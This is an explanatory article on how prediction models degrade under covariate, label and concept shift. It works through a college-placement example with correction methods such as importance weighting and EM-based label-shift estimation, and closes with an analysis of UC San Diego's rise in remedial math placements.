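In words, the error on new cases is at most the error on old cases, plus a term for how far the mix of features has moved, plus a term for how badly the best single rule does on both. The distance *d* looks for two rules in the class that disagree much more often in one cohort than in the other:

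*d* = 2 max |P_train(*h* ≠ *h*′) − P_use(*h* ≠ *h*′)|.

A college can estimate it from features alone, so it can do this as soon as the new scores arrive. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest value of err_train + err_use that any single rule in the class can reach. To estimate *λ*, the college needs labels from the new cohort.

In the running example, suppose the class contains every rule that assigns a pass or a fail to each of the three scores. The 50% cut-off rule has an error of 28% on past students. Two rules that differ only on low scorers disagree about 30% of the old cohort and 50% of the new one, so ½*d* is 20%. No rule has a lower combined error on the two cohorts than the cut-off rule, whose errors of 28% and 29% add up to 57%, so *λ* is 57%. The three terms of the bound sum to 105%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

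Most of that comes from *λ*, which includes the unavoidable uncertainty about who will pass once for each cohort. A 2019 version of the bound by Zhao and colleagues, which Chen and Xia reproduce, replaces *λ* with the average difference between the old and new pass rates at each score. Under pure covariate shift that difference is zero, and the bound falls to 48%, compared with a true error of 29%. Where overlap fails, the replacement term is undefined for the reason given above, so a college cannot use the tighter bound in the case where it would most want a guarantee.

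### Tests on groups left out of training

The bounds allow for far worse results than the example produces, so experiments are needed to measure the typical loss. WILDS had no education dataset for such experiments, though Koh and colleagues hoped to include one later. They described substantial shifts in education. For instance, automatic essay scorers had learned the biases of human raters and gave longer essays higher scores. They also wrote that a model for scoring grammar should work for essays on any topic.

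Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, filled part of this gap. They assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from tables of the kind a college keeps. In each they set aside certain groups, trained on the others, and compared accuracy on unused cases from the training groups with accuracy on the groups set aside. They tested 19 methods, tuning each with 100 trials per task. These five tasks show the range, with the loss for a tuned model built from decision trees:

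| What the model predicts | Group set aside | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share of "yes" outcomes, training groups → group set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer is correct (ASSISTments) | 10 schools | 34.5 | 69.5% → 43.7% |
| Borrower falls behind on a home-equity loan | Applicants with poor outside credit ratings | 22.6 | 25.5% → 56.9% |
| College has a low completion rate | Certain types of college | 11.2 | 12.7% → 31.1% |
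| Child has raised blood lead | Poorer households | 5.1 | 2.9% → 8.0% |
| Adult earns at least $56,000 | New England | 1.3 | 32.1% → 39.8% |

ASSISTments is a free online tutoring platform for American students in grades 3 to 12. The training data contained about 2.1 million answers from about 700 schools in 2012–13, and the test at ten other schools used 1,906 answers. LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, predicted whether an answer was right with 93.6% accuracy at schools in the training data and 59.1% at the new ones. Since 56.3% of the answers at the new schools were wrong, predicting "wrong" every time would have been almost as accurate there.

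That result should alarm a school that buys a system trained elsewhere, but it doesn't isolate the effect of covariate shift. The share of correct answers could have fallen because the new schools had a different mix of students and exercises, because the same features went with different results there, or both. Gardner and colleagues say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of such changes. Across their tasks, the loss of accuracy was clearly related to the change in the share of "yes" outcomes (a correlation of about 0.7), but not to their measure of covariate shift.

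Part of that correlation comes from using accuracy as the measure. On the blood-lead task, all twelve methods that Gardner and colleagues ran scored 97.1% on the training groups and 92.0% on the poorer households. A system that predicted "no raised lead" for every child would get exactly the same scores. The five-point loss reflects how many children had raised lead in each group, and doesn't measure how well the models ranked the children.

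The headline figures also overstate the typical danger, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant loss. Where several ways of dividing the data seemed plausible, they chose one with a large loss. For example, setting aside a hospital produced no loss in predicting sepsis, so they divided patients by length of stay instead.

Within those limits, methods that were more accurate on familiar groups were generally more accurate on new ones too, with a correlation of 0.81. No method eliminated the loss of accuracy on new groups, and those designed for robustness mostly narrowed the gap by doing worse on familiar groups. The experiment did not test importance weighting because that method needs the features of the new cases, which were withheld.

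### Newer models for tables

Since then, tabular foundation models have overtaken decision trees on many standard tests. These are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A college would give such a model its past records and a new student's features, and get a prediction without fitting a model of its own. In TabPFN-3, one of the best known, the predicted chance of passing is the total weight the network gives to past students who passed. This is similar to nearest neighbours, but with a learned measure of similarity instead of a fixed distance.

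The newer models are often more accurate, but there is little sign that their performance drops less when the cases change. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on TableShift's loan, blood-lead and voting tasks. The losses ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC, and the models that did best on familiar groups again tended to do best on new ones. Loza and colleagues conclude that these models have no inherent robustness to shift. They say that every model did worse on the new groups, but also report that some did marginally better. Their losses can't be compared with the 22.6 points on the loan task in the table above, because AUC measures only the order of the predictions, and a change in the share of "yes" outcomes can reduce accuracy without changing that order. They also didn't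 test any of the older methods or use the ASSISTments task.

*Beyond IID* (2026) makes a wider comparison, of 11 models on 142 datasets. The three tabular foundation models did well on ordinary random splits and remained competitive on predictions about later periods, for tables of up to 100,000 rows. They did worse than decision trees and conventional neural networks when the test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. For a college, the equivalent is a feeder school that has never sent it a student.

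Three months later, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that the company's new model came first overall on the same benchmark. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best rivals on unseen groups and later periods. When larger tables were included, tuned conventional networks still led on both. These rankings only compare models with each other, so a model can rise in them even if its performance drops as much as before between old cases and new ones.

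*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) points out that conventional deep networks train in repeated passes over the data, and that developers must choose which version to keep without any data from the later period in which they will use it. The paper adds that shifts also occur within the training data. When the records of ten cohorts are pooled, the average mix of students may match none of the cohorts.

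*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two tabular foundation models on 14 datasets and found that the effect of a shift on accuracy ranged from catastrophic to benign. A college therefore can't estimate its own likely loss of accuracy from an average over other datasets.

Average accuracy can also hide much lower accuracy for some groups of students. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a population of four groups. Two groups each made up 45% of the training data and the other two 5% each, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN-3's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst one. For a typical member of a small group, 23% of the weight behind the prediction fell on past cases from the same group, compared with 97% for a member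 of a large group. Predictions for the small groups were in effect based mostly on other groups' outcomes, as with the low scorers whose 50 neighbours included 40 middle scorers.

Kim and colleagues then retrained 0.016% of the model's parameters to reduce its error on the worst-off groups, which it first had to infer from the data. The typical weight on a small group's own cases rose to 56%, and accuracy in the worst group improved both in the simulation and on real datasets. Unlike the robust methods in TableShift, this method kept average accuracy competitive. However, it can only redistribute weight among past students in the record, so it cannot help a group with no past members.

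A model's overall accuracy may hardly change when some students are missing from its training data. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, removed 70% of the minority students with high admission-test scores from a dataset on law students, then trained several models on 500 of the remaining records. TabPFN's accuracy was 89%, against 90% with an unbiased sample of the same size. Among people with the same actual outcome, its rates of favourable predictions differed between groups by 0.33, which was more than for logistic regression (0.27) or a random forest (0.23). The missing students can't be the main cause of TabPFN's difference, since it was larger, at 0.49, with the unbiased sample. Liu and colleagues call their set-up covariate shift, but they describe selection as depending on the outcome as well as the features. Selection of that kind can change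 the pass rate at a given score, and weights based on features alone would not correct that change.

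## When the share of students who succeed changes (label shift)

Suppose a year of disrupted schooling leaves fewer students ready for the advanced course. The placement test is the same, and ready and unready students each score as they did before. If readiness alone determines who passes the course, this is a label shift, because fewer students pass but P(X|Y), the distribution of scores among those who pass and among those who fail, stays the same.

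In a new cohort, label shift is only a hypothesis. A harder syllabus, for instance, would turn some former passes into fails, so the failing group would have better scores than before. Label shift is certain only when it comes from how somebody built the record. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) starts from medical studies that recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, however common the disease really is. A college would create the same mismatch if it trained its system on 500 passes and 500 fails when 60% of its students pass.

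Label shift normally changes both the mix of scores, P(X), and the pass rate at each score, P(Y|X), though its name can suggest that only the overall pass rate changes. P(X) is an average of the passing and failing students' score patterns, weighted by the size of each group, so fewer passes normally mean fewer high scores. To show how P(Y|X) can change, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but much stronger evidence during an epidemic. The survey by Tamang and colleagues has no separate category for label shift, but under its definitions most label shifts would count as "semantic shift", its term for any change in P(Y|X).

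### Correcting the predicted chances

In the running example, 60% of past students passed. Low, middle and high scorers made up 15%, 40% and 45% of the passes, and 52.5%, 40% and 7.5% of the fails. If only 40% of the next 1,000 students would pass, and those patterns hold, the new cohort looks like this:

| Score | Would pass | Would fail | New students | Old chance | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
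| Low | 60 | 315 | 375 | 30% | 16% |
| Middle | 160 | 240 | 400 | 60% | 40% |
| High | 180 | 45 | 225 | 90% | 80% |

A college that knows the new pass rate can get the last column without retraining anything. Let *p* be the old pass rate, *q* the new one, and *r* the old chance for a given score. Bayes' rule gives the new chance as

*r*′ = (*q*/*p*) *r* / [(*q*/*p*) *r* + ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) (1 − *r*)].

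For middle scorers, the numerator is (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4 and the second term of the denominator is (0.6/0.4) × 0.4 = 0.6, so the new chance of passing is 40%. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. It multiplies every student's odds by the same number, here (0.4/0.6) / (0.6/0.4) = 4/9.

Middle scorers' chance of passing drops below the 50% cut-off. If the college keeps using the old chances, it puts 625 students into the advanced course, of whom 285 fail, and keeps out 60 low scorers who would have passed, so it misplaces 345 students in total. If it uses the corrected chances, it admits only the 225 high scorers and misplaces 265 students, 220 of them by wrongly holding them back.

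Multiplying every student's odds by the same number leaves the students in the same order. AUC doesn't change under a pure label shift, so a college that monitored only AUC would see nothing wrong, even after the new outcomes came in.

### Estimating the new pass rate from scores alone

Nobody knows *q* at placement time. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that new labels are expensive or even infeasible to obtain in many applications. Under label shift, though, the new scores are enough to estimate *q*.

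With a 50% cut-off, the system predicts a pass for middle and high scorers. In the old record it did so for 510 of the 600 students who passed, a true-positive rate of 85%, and for 190 of the 400 who failed, a false-positive rate of 47.5%. These two rates depend only on the score patterns within each group, so they carry over to the new cohort. There the system predicts a pass for 62.5%, and so

0.625 = 0.85*q* + 0.475(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = (0.625 − 0.475) / (0.85 − 0.475) = 0.40.

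The raw predictions reflect less than half of the drop in the pass rate. The share of students predicted to pass fell by only 7.5 percentage points, from 70% to 62.5%, while the true pass rate fell by 20 points.

The four rates (true and false positives, true and false negatives) form a confusion matrix. Saerens and colleagues described this calculation as the standard procedure, and Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version in 1966. Lipton and colleagues contributed a general proof that the estimate converges on the truth for any fixed predictor, even a biased or badly calibrated one, provided that label shift holds, that every outcome in the new data also occurs in the old, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, the matrix is invertible if the true- and false-positive rates differ. If the cut-off were 25%,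 the system would predict a pass for everyone, both rates would be 100%, and the equation would have no unique solution. In such cases, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted chances themselves.

Even when the rates differ, dividing by a small gap magnifies chance errors. In the example, the gap is 0.375, so with 1,000 students in each cohort, the estimated pass rate of 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The 95% range is about 28% to 52%, which barely includes pass rates at which middle scorers would belong in the advanced course.

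Saerens and colleagues proposed a different estimate, which uses the predicted chances instead of pass-or-fail predictions. It is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way of fitting a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the new labels. It alternates between two steps:

1. Take a guess at the new pass rate and correct every new student's chance with Bayes' rule.
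2. Average the corrected chances over the cohort, and use the average as the next guess.

The first guess is the old rate of 60%, which leaves the chances at their uncorrected values of 30%, 60% and 90%. Their average over the new cohort is 55.5%, which becomes the next guess. Correcting the chances with 55.5% gives an average of 51.9%, the next round gives 49.1%, and after twelve rounds the guess is 40.8%. It settles at 40%, where the corrected chances are 16%, 40% and 80% and their average over the new cohort is also 40%. In general, each round makes the observed scores at least as probable as before, given the old score patterns. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation.

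EM usually gives a better estimate than the confusion-matrix method, which uses only pass-or-fail predictions and so treats middle and high scorers alike, although a high score is much better evidence of a pass. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) attribute the confusion-matrix method's weaker results to this kind of lost information. In the example, chance variation in the new cohort alone would give a standard error of 4.1 points with the confusion matrix and 3.2 with EM. Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on a diabetes dataset, training on equal classes and testing on a sample in which one class made up 20%. EM estimated that share at 24.8% and the confusion matrix at 31.3%. Correcting the predictions raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% with EM's estimate and to 74.4% with the confusion matrix's. Using the true share would have raised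 it to 78.3%.

These gains were measured under favourable conditions. Saerens and colleagues set the 20% share by leaving out patients from one class, and Lipton and colleagues resampled images by label. Both procedures ensured that label shift held, but it may not hold in a real cohort.

### When the estimates fail

EM depends on calibration. Suppose the system predicts pass rates of 40%, 60% and 80% for the three scores, when the true old rates are 30%, 60% and 90%. Its average prediction for the old cohort is still correct, at 60%. For the new cohort, however, EM estimates a pass rate of 30% instead of 40%, because when the predicted chances vary too little, it takes a bigger shift to explain the same fall in scores. The confusion-matrix estimate is still 40%, because its two rates come from past students' actual results. A college can recalibrate the system first, but *ELSA* (2023) points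 out that there are many ways to do so and that it is hard to choose between them when they give different results.

Both methods fail if the shift is not label shift. In the previous section's cohort of 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high scorers, the pass rate at each score was unchanged, and 51% of the students would pass. The confusion-matrix method would estimate 6.7%, and EM would estimate 25.7%. Either correction would move all 300 middle scorers to the preparatory course, although 60% of them would pass the advanced one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* reports the same weakness in experiments where every method tested, including EM, got markedly worse when the patterns within each class changed.

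Middle scorers are 40% of the past students who passed and 40% of those who failed, so under label shift they must be about 40% of any cohort. They are 30% of this one, which suggests that the label shift assumption is wrong here. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which reweights the old record to the estimated pass rate and tests whether the resulting mix of features matches the new one. An impossible estimate, such as a negative pass rate, would also be a warning. The equation would give a negative rate if the system predicted a pass for under 47.5% of new students, and in a large cohort that would be hard to attribute to chance.

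### Two explanations for the same scores

The cohort of 375 low, 400 middle and 225 high scorers passes that check perfectly. But covariate shift can produce exactly the same scores. Perhaps the college recruited more widely, and each score still has its old pass rate:

| Score | New students | Chance if covariate shift | Chance if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 375 | 30% | 16% |
| Middle | 400 | 60% | 40% |
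| High | 225 | 90% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 55.5% | 40% |

With a 50% cut-off, 625 students go to the advanced course under the first explanation and 225 under the second. The difference is the 400 middle scorers, and choosing the wrong explanation, whichever it is, misplaces 80 more students than choosing the right one. Data from more students would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same mix of scores however large the cohort is. Saerens and colleagues recommend a likelihood-ratio test before any correction, since needless correction slightly lowered accuracy in their simulation, but this test cannot distinguish the explanations either. In the example the test statistic is about 38, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level, but it depends only on the scores and would be the same under covariate shift.

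Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related limit for systems that may return several plausible labels instead of one. If the joint distribution can change in any way, two populations can match the same old records and the same new features yet have different hidden labels. A rule that uses no new labels and is reliable for both populations must then return larger sets of labels than one of them requires. For a middle scorer, the rule would return "pass or fail", which is correct but doesn't determine where to place the student.

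The college can tell the two explanations apart with a small number of new outcomes. If it put 100 middle scorers, picked at random, into the advanced course, the chance that more than half pass would be about 97% under covariate shift and about 2% under label shift. But the results come at the end of the course, too late to help place the cohort that supplied them unless the college runs a trial early.

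A college can instead choose between assuming covariate shift and label shift by considering the cause. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, suggests basing the choice on whether the features cause the label. For a college, that means asking what caused the shift. A new minimum score points to covariate shift, and lost schooling looks more like label shift. Neither assumption is exactly true of placement, since a student's knowledge affects both the score and the result, but Lipton and colleagues say that label shift may still be a good approximation in such cases.

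### Both changes at once

Lost schooling and a new minimum score could affect the same cohort. Factorizable joint shift is a model of such combinations. It assumes that

P_use(*x*,*y*) = *a*(*x*) *b*(*y*) P_train(*x*,*y*),

where *a* depends only on the score and *b* only on the outcome. If *b* is constant, the result is a covariate shift, and if *a* is constant, it is a label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, a 2026 paper also by Tasche, shows that every shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

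Dividing the equation for a pass by the equation for a fail cancels *a*(*x*). The odds of passing at every score therefore change by one common factor, *b*(pass)/*b*(fail). The new mix of scores doesn't determine that factor. These three values all fit the cohort of 375, 400 and 225 exactly:

| Factor on the odds | Chance for middle scorers | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 60% | 55.5% |
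| 2/3 | 50% | 47.6% |
| 4/9 (label shift) | 40% | 40% |

The model was introduced by He and colleagues, who hoped to estimate it from features alone so that users would not have to choose between the two simpler assumptions. Tasche showed in 2022 that this is impossible without further assumptions, and advised caution about their method. When there are two outcomes, the factor has a single solution if the overall pass rate is available from another source, such as official statistics.

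The 2026 paper extends the model and the EM method to labels that are numbers, such as a final mark. With such labels, there may be more than one answer even if we assume label shift. In the paper's example, the feature has only two values, and the share with the first value rises from about 16% to 40%. EM started from three different guesses and reproduced the 40% almost exactly each time, but it produced three clearly different label distributions. A college that predicted marks from three score bands could face the same problem.

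Factorizable joint shift can also fail to cover the most natural explanation of a weaker cohort, in which readiness affects the result but doesn't determine it. Suppose 90% of ready students pass and 15% of unready ones do. Of the ready students, 10% score low, 40% middle and 50% high. Of the unready students, 60% score low, 40% middle and none high. If 60% of students are ready, these figures reproduce the old record exactly, including the pass rates of 30%, 60% and 90% for low, middle and high scorers. If the share of ready students falls to 45% and nothing else changes, they also reproduce the new mix of 375 low, 400 middle and 225 high scorers.

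The chances of passing are now 24% for low scorers, about 49% for middle scorers and 90% for high scorers. This isn't a label shift, because unready students, whose scores are lower, now make up a larger share of those who pass. It isn't factorizable either, because the odds fall by about a quarter for low scorers, by more than a third for middle scorers and not at all for high scorers. Even if the college knew the correct overall pass rate, also about 49%, it would use the factorizable model to estimate a 51% chance for middle scorers and place them in the advanced course.

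*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* allows for changes of this kind by splitting each outcome into unknown subgroups, such as ready and unready students among those who pass, and letting the subgroups' sizes change separately. The method needs features that can distinguish the subgroups, and a single score with three values cannot.

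## When the same score comes to mean something different (concept shift)

Covariate shift and label shift normally change the mix of scores, which a college can see before the course starts. Concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), can leave the mix unchanged. Students with a given score then pass more or less often than earlier students with the same score, and the college cannot detect this from the new scores alone.

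In the running example, suppose the next cohort again has 300 low, 400 middle and 300 high scorers, but only 45% of the middle scorers would now pass:

| Score | Students | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Old passes | New passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 30% | 30% | 90 | 90 |
| Middle | 400 | 60% | 45% | 240 | 180 |
| High | 300 | 90% | 90% | 270 | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 54% | 600 | 540 |

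The system still gives middle scorers a 60% chance of passing, so it puts 700 students in the advanced course. Its predictions imply that 190 of them will fail, but 250 do. It misplaces 340 students in total, up from 280. A college that knew the new rate would move the middle scorers to the preparatory course and misplace 300.

Neither of the earlier corrections helps. Every importance weight is 1, because the mix of scores hasn't changed. The system still predicts a pass for 70% of the cohort, so the confusion-matrix method puts the overall pass rate at the old 60%. EM also stops at 60%, in its first round. The results at the end of the course reveal the change, since a fall of 15 points among 400 students is about six standard errors, but by then the college has placed the whole cohort.

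An improvement can stay hidden for longer. If the pass rate of low scorers rose from 30% to 55%, the old system would keep 165 students out of a course they would have passed. None of them would take it, so no result would contradict the prediction.

### Why a score's meaning changes

Grade inflation can hide a weaker cohort completely. Suppose the feature is a school grade instead of a test score, and take the earlier cohort of 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high scorers, of whom 51% would pass. Teachers now mark more generously. They give a middle grade to 200 students who would once have got a low one, and a high grade to 100 who would once have got a middle one. If these students are typical of their old groups, the college sees the following:

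| New grade | Students | Grade under the old standard | Would pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 300 low | 90 | 30% |
| Middle | 400 | 200 low, 200 middle | 180 | 45% |
| High | 300 | 100 middle, 200 high | 240 | 80% |

The mix of grades is back to 300, 400 and 300. Retraining on this cohort's results would correct the three pass rates, but it could not separate the two kinds of student who now share a middle grade. If every grade had risen by the same amount, and the scale had room at the top, retraining would have fixed the problem completely.

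A test publisher can produce a similar effect by renorming, which means comparing students with a new reference group. Many tests report how far a raw score *x* lies from the reference group's mean *μ*, in units of its standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

If the old group averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a raw score of 54 gives a *z* of 0.4. If a weaker new group averages 46 with the same standard deviation, a raw score of 50 also gives a *z* of 0.4. A college that keeps its cut-off at 0.4 has lowered its standard by four raw points without deciding to.

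Replacing a test raises the same difficulty. The *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025), from the University of California (UC), San Diego, describes how the campus changed its writing placement. The old UC-wide exam, discontinued in 2023, judged students by one essay on one passage. In the campus's replacement, students describe their schooling, respond to several readings and say which course they think suits them, mostly without supervision. By 2024 the share of first-year students in preparatory writing courses was back at its 2018 level of about 19%. The workgroup asked for a separate study rather than take this as proof that students wrote as well as before, because the placement process, students' schooling and the available AI tools had all changed.

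Lost schooling affects test scores and transcripts differently. A student who missed half of algebra will probably do worse on an algebra test, but their transcript may still show a pass. During the pandemic, many Californian schools moved classes from letter grades to pass or fail, and teachers often relaxed their standards. The same lost schooling can therefore be mostly a label shift for a college that places students by a test and a concept shift for one that uses transcripts.

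AI-assisted coursework also makes grades a weaker measure of what students can do unaided. The UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Chair Statement on the Math Preparedness Crisis* lists AI systems and Chegg, a homework-help website, among the national causes of weaker preparation. One of six tutors the department interviewed guessed that students in its lowest course had relied on AI or online tools at school. This evidence is thin, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, too late to explain the rise in remedial placements up to that autumn. Generous marking and AI-assisted coursework can both produce a good grade followed by a poor result in a supervised exam, so the gap alone can't show which one occurred.

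The label can change while the students stay the same. If the college raises the pass mark in the advanced course, fewer students with each score will pass. The resulting table could match the first one in this section, but the remedy is different. If the college kept its past students' exam marks, it can relabel them using the new pass mark and retrain the model at once. If the students have changed, the college has to wait for new results.

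### How often P(Y|X) changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind, although existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift. They also warned that earlier findings about how methods perform can fail when P(Y|X) changes. This may include the rule of thumb from Gardner and colleagues' experiments that models which do better on familiar groups also do better on new ones. The five datasets cover subjects such as income and traffic accidents, so they don't establish how common concept shift is in course placement.

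Researchers need outcomes from the new cases to separate the kinds of shift. They can then compare old and new outcomes over the same mix of features, so that any difference comes from the change in P(Y|X). Suppose a new cohort has 500 low, 300 middle and 200 high scorers, and middle scorers now pass at 45%. The 50% cut-off rule still predicts that middle scorers will pass, and it is wrong for 33.5% of the cohort, up from 28% in the old record. With the old pass rates, it would be wrong for 29%. So 1 percentage point of the increase comes from the new mix and 4.5 points come from the changed pass rate.

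The bound by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, uses a similar quantity. In the example that opened this section, the mix is unchanged and the average difference in pass rates is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. Adding this to the old error of 28% gives 34%, which equals the true error. For new students with no match in the record, researchers can use Chen and Xia's measure instead.

### Mathematics placement at UC San Diego

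UC San Diego's mathematics department places new students in courses by an exam or by other results, such as college credit or scores on the SAT or ACT, the two main American admissions tests. Students who aren't ready for calculus take precalculus (Math 3C and Math 4C). In 2016 the department added a remedial course below these, Math 2, for fewer than 100 students a year. In 2024 it redesigned Math 2 to cover grades 1 to 8 and created Math 3B for the high-school material.

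The UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses* gives the numbers for each autumn's first-year students. The last column shows how many came from LCFF+ schools. These are Californian public schools where more than 75% of pupils qualify for free or reduced-price meals, are learning English or are in foster care.

| Autumn | First-year students | Math 2 | Math 2 or 3B | Any course below calculus | From LCFF+ schools |
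|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,997 | 48 (0.8%) | 48 (0.8%) | 864 (14.4%) | 1,039 (17.3%) |
| 2020 | 6,449 | 32 (0.5%) | 32 (0.5%) | 897 (13.9%) | 814 (12.6%) |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 191 (2.5%) | 191 (2.5%) | 1,517 (20.2%) | 894 (11.9%) |
| 2022 | 6,551 | 390 (6.0%) | 390 (6.0%) | 1,852 (28.3%) | 1,790 (27.3%) |
| 2023 | 6,992 | 490 (7.0%) | 490 (7.0%) | 1,891 (27.0%) | 1,850 (26.5%) |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 528 (7.2%) | 916 (12.5%) | 1,576 (21.5%) | 1,799 (24.6%) |
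| 2025 | 7,799 | 665 (8.5%) | 921 (11.8%) | 1,283 (16.5%) | 1,553 (19.9%) |

The workgroup's headline figure is a nearly thirtyfold rise in students below high-school level, from 32 in 2020 to 921 in 2025. Measured from 2019, the rise is nineteenfold. The share of the class in courses below calculus doubled between 2020 and 2022, but most of that increase had reversed by 2025. The number of students in precalculus fell from 1,401 in 2023 to 362 in 2025. The latest cohorts thus contain fewer students who are not ready for calculus, but the department places most of those students lower than it used to.

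### The end of admissions tests and the new intake

In 2020 the Regents, UC's governing board, voted to drop the SAT and ACT from admissions, against the advice of a faculty task force. The change began with the students who entered in 2021. Applications to UC from Californians rose 18% between 2020 and 2024, and admissions came to rely more on school grades.

The effect of the missing scores on admissions is harder to judge. UC San Diego's workgroup acknowledges that the university never used them robustly to choose students, even when it required them. They mattered more for placement. For over two decades, the department had found that the SAT mathematics score was the best single predictor of placement, and it still accepts scores from students who have them. It treats a score above 600 as an accurate predictor of success in Math 3C. Akil Bello's *Crisis Construction*, a hostile critique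 of the workgroup, replies that, according to College Board research, a student with a 600 at such a university has about a 60% chance of earning a B or better. Both claims can be true, because a student can pass with less than a B.

The intake from poorer schools changed abruptly. Between 2021 and 2022, San Diego's admission rate for applicants from LCFF+ schools rose from 35% to 44%, and the share of those admitted who enrolled rose from 23% to 30%. The number of new students from these schools doubled. The workgroup reports that 159 of the 199 additional Math 2 students in 2022 came from LCFF+ schools, which makes the intake look like the main cause. Its figures, combined with the department's table, allow a closer check:

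| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LCFF+ schools | 894 | 1,790 | 1,553 |
| … of whom in Math 2 or 3B | 106 (12%) | 265 (15%) | 492 (32%) |
| All other first-year students | 6,622 | 4,761 | 6,246 |
| … of whom in Math 2 or 3B | 85 (1.3%) | 125 (2.6%) | 429 (6.9%) |

If both groups had kept their 2021 rates, the class of 2022 would have had about 273 students in Math 2, and the class of 2025 about 264 in the two lowest courses. The new mix and size of the class therefore account for about 80 of the 199 students added in 2022, but only about 70 of the 730 added by 2025. The rest comes from higher rates within each group. Bello also points out that remedial numbers rose by 136% while LCFF+ enrolment was falling. He puts the fall at 18%, but on the department's figures for 2022 to 2025 it was 13%. The workgroup says that remedial numbers would have grown considerably even if San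 Diego had admitted nobody from these schools.

If type of school is the only feature, this is a large concept shift, because students from the same type of school became far more likely to need a remedial course. With more detailed features, part of it might count as a change of mix instead. For instance, the "other" group includes students from outside California, and the non-resident share of all new students, including transfers, fell from 27.5% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2022.

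### What school grades still predicted

Transcripts did little to help the university find the students who would need Math 2. Among the 2024 entrants who tested below middle-school level, 94% had gone beyond the required high-school courses. The highest course was precalculus or calculus for 42% of them, and the last course was statistics for another 44%. More than a quarter of the students in Math 2 had a perfect 4.0 average in school mathematics.

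The workgroup puts the correlation between a student's average mathematics grade and the placement result at about 0.25. In a simple linear prediction, grades would then account for about 6% of the variation in placement results. Grades may always have predicted placement poorly, so the low correlation alone doesn't prove that they have lost meaning. The university also selects students partly on grades, which weakens the correlation by reducing the variation in grades among those it admits.

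The trend is better evidence of a shift. Between 2020 and 2023, average school mathematics grades rose slightly in almost every placement group, while the share of students in Math 2 rose from 0.5% to 7.0%. A pure label shift would have left the grades within each group unchanged. Because grades and remedial placements rose together, students with a given grade became more likely to be placed in remedial math.

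The university tried using these grades anyway. For the 2025 cohort, admissions staff calculated an average from mathematics courses alone and used it to reject some applicants with lower overall ratings whose chosen majors required calculus. They also raised the admission standard somewhat for applicants from LCFF+ schools. The workgroup estimates that the grade rule kept several hundred applicants from getting an offer. The number of students in Math 2 and 3B still rose from 916 to 921, but the 2025 class was larger, and at the 2024 rate about 976 of its students would have been in those courses.

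### Changed students or a changed measure

Just Equations, a Californian group that works on access to mathematics education, accepts in *Gazing at vs. Bridging the Math Preparation Gap* (October 2026) that preparation has declined but argues that the workgroup's report exaggerates the decline. It points out that the university raised the threshold for precalculus and banned calculators from the placement exam. Either change would have sent more students to remedial courses even if they knew as much as before. It adds that San Diego's two courses hold nearly 80% of all remedial enrolments across UC's nine undergraduate campuses. California's state universities and community colleges have largely stopped offering such courses, and one college near San Diego puts most of its science students straight into calculus with extra support. On this view, the number of "remedial" students depends partly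 on which courses a university chooses to offer.

The department had already answered an earlier version of the argument, and it agrees about the thresholds. In autumn 2023, 34% of students in Math 3C failed, so the department created Math 3B and raised the standard for entering Math 3C. The department says this change was the main reason for the jump from 490 students to 916, and that most of the new Math 3B students would previously have gone into Math 3C. Burke (2026), in *Amid rise in first-year students unprepared for college math*, gave the same jump as a sign of the growing problem, but it mainly reflects a change in how students were labelled.

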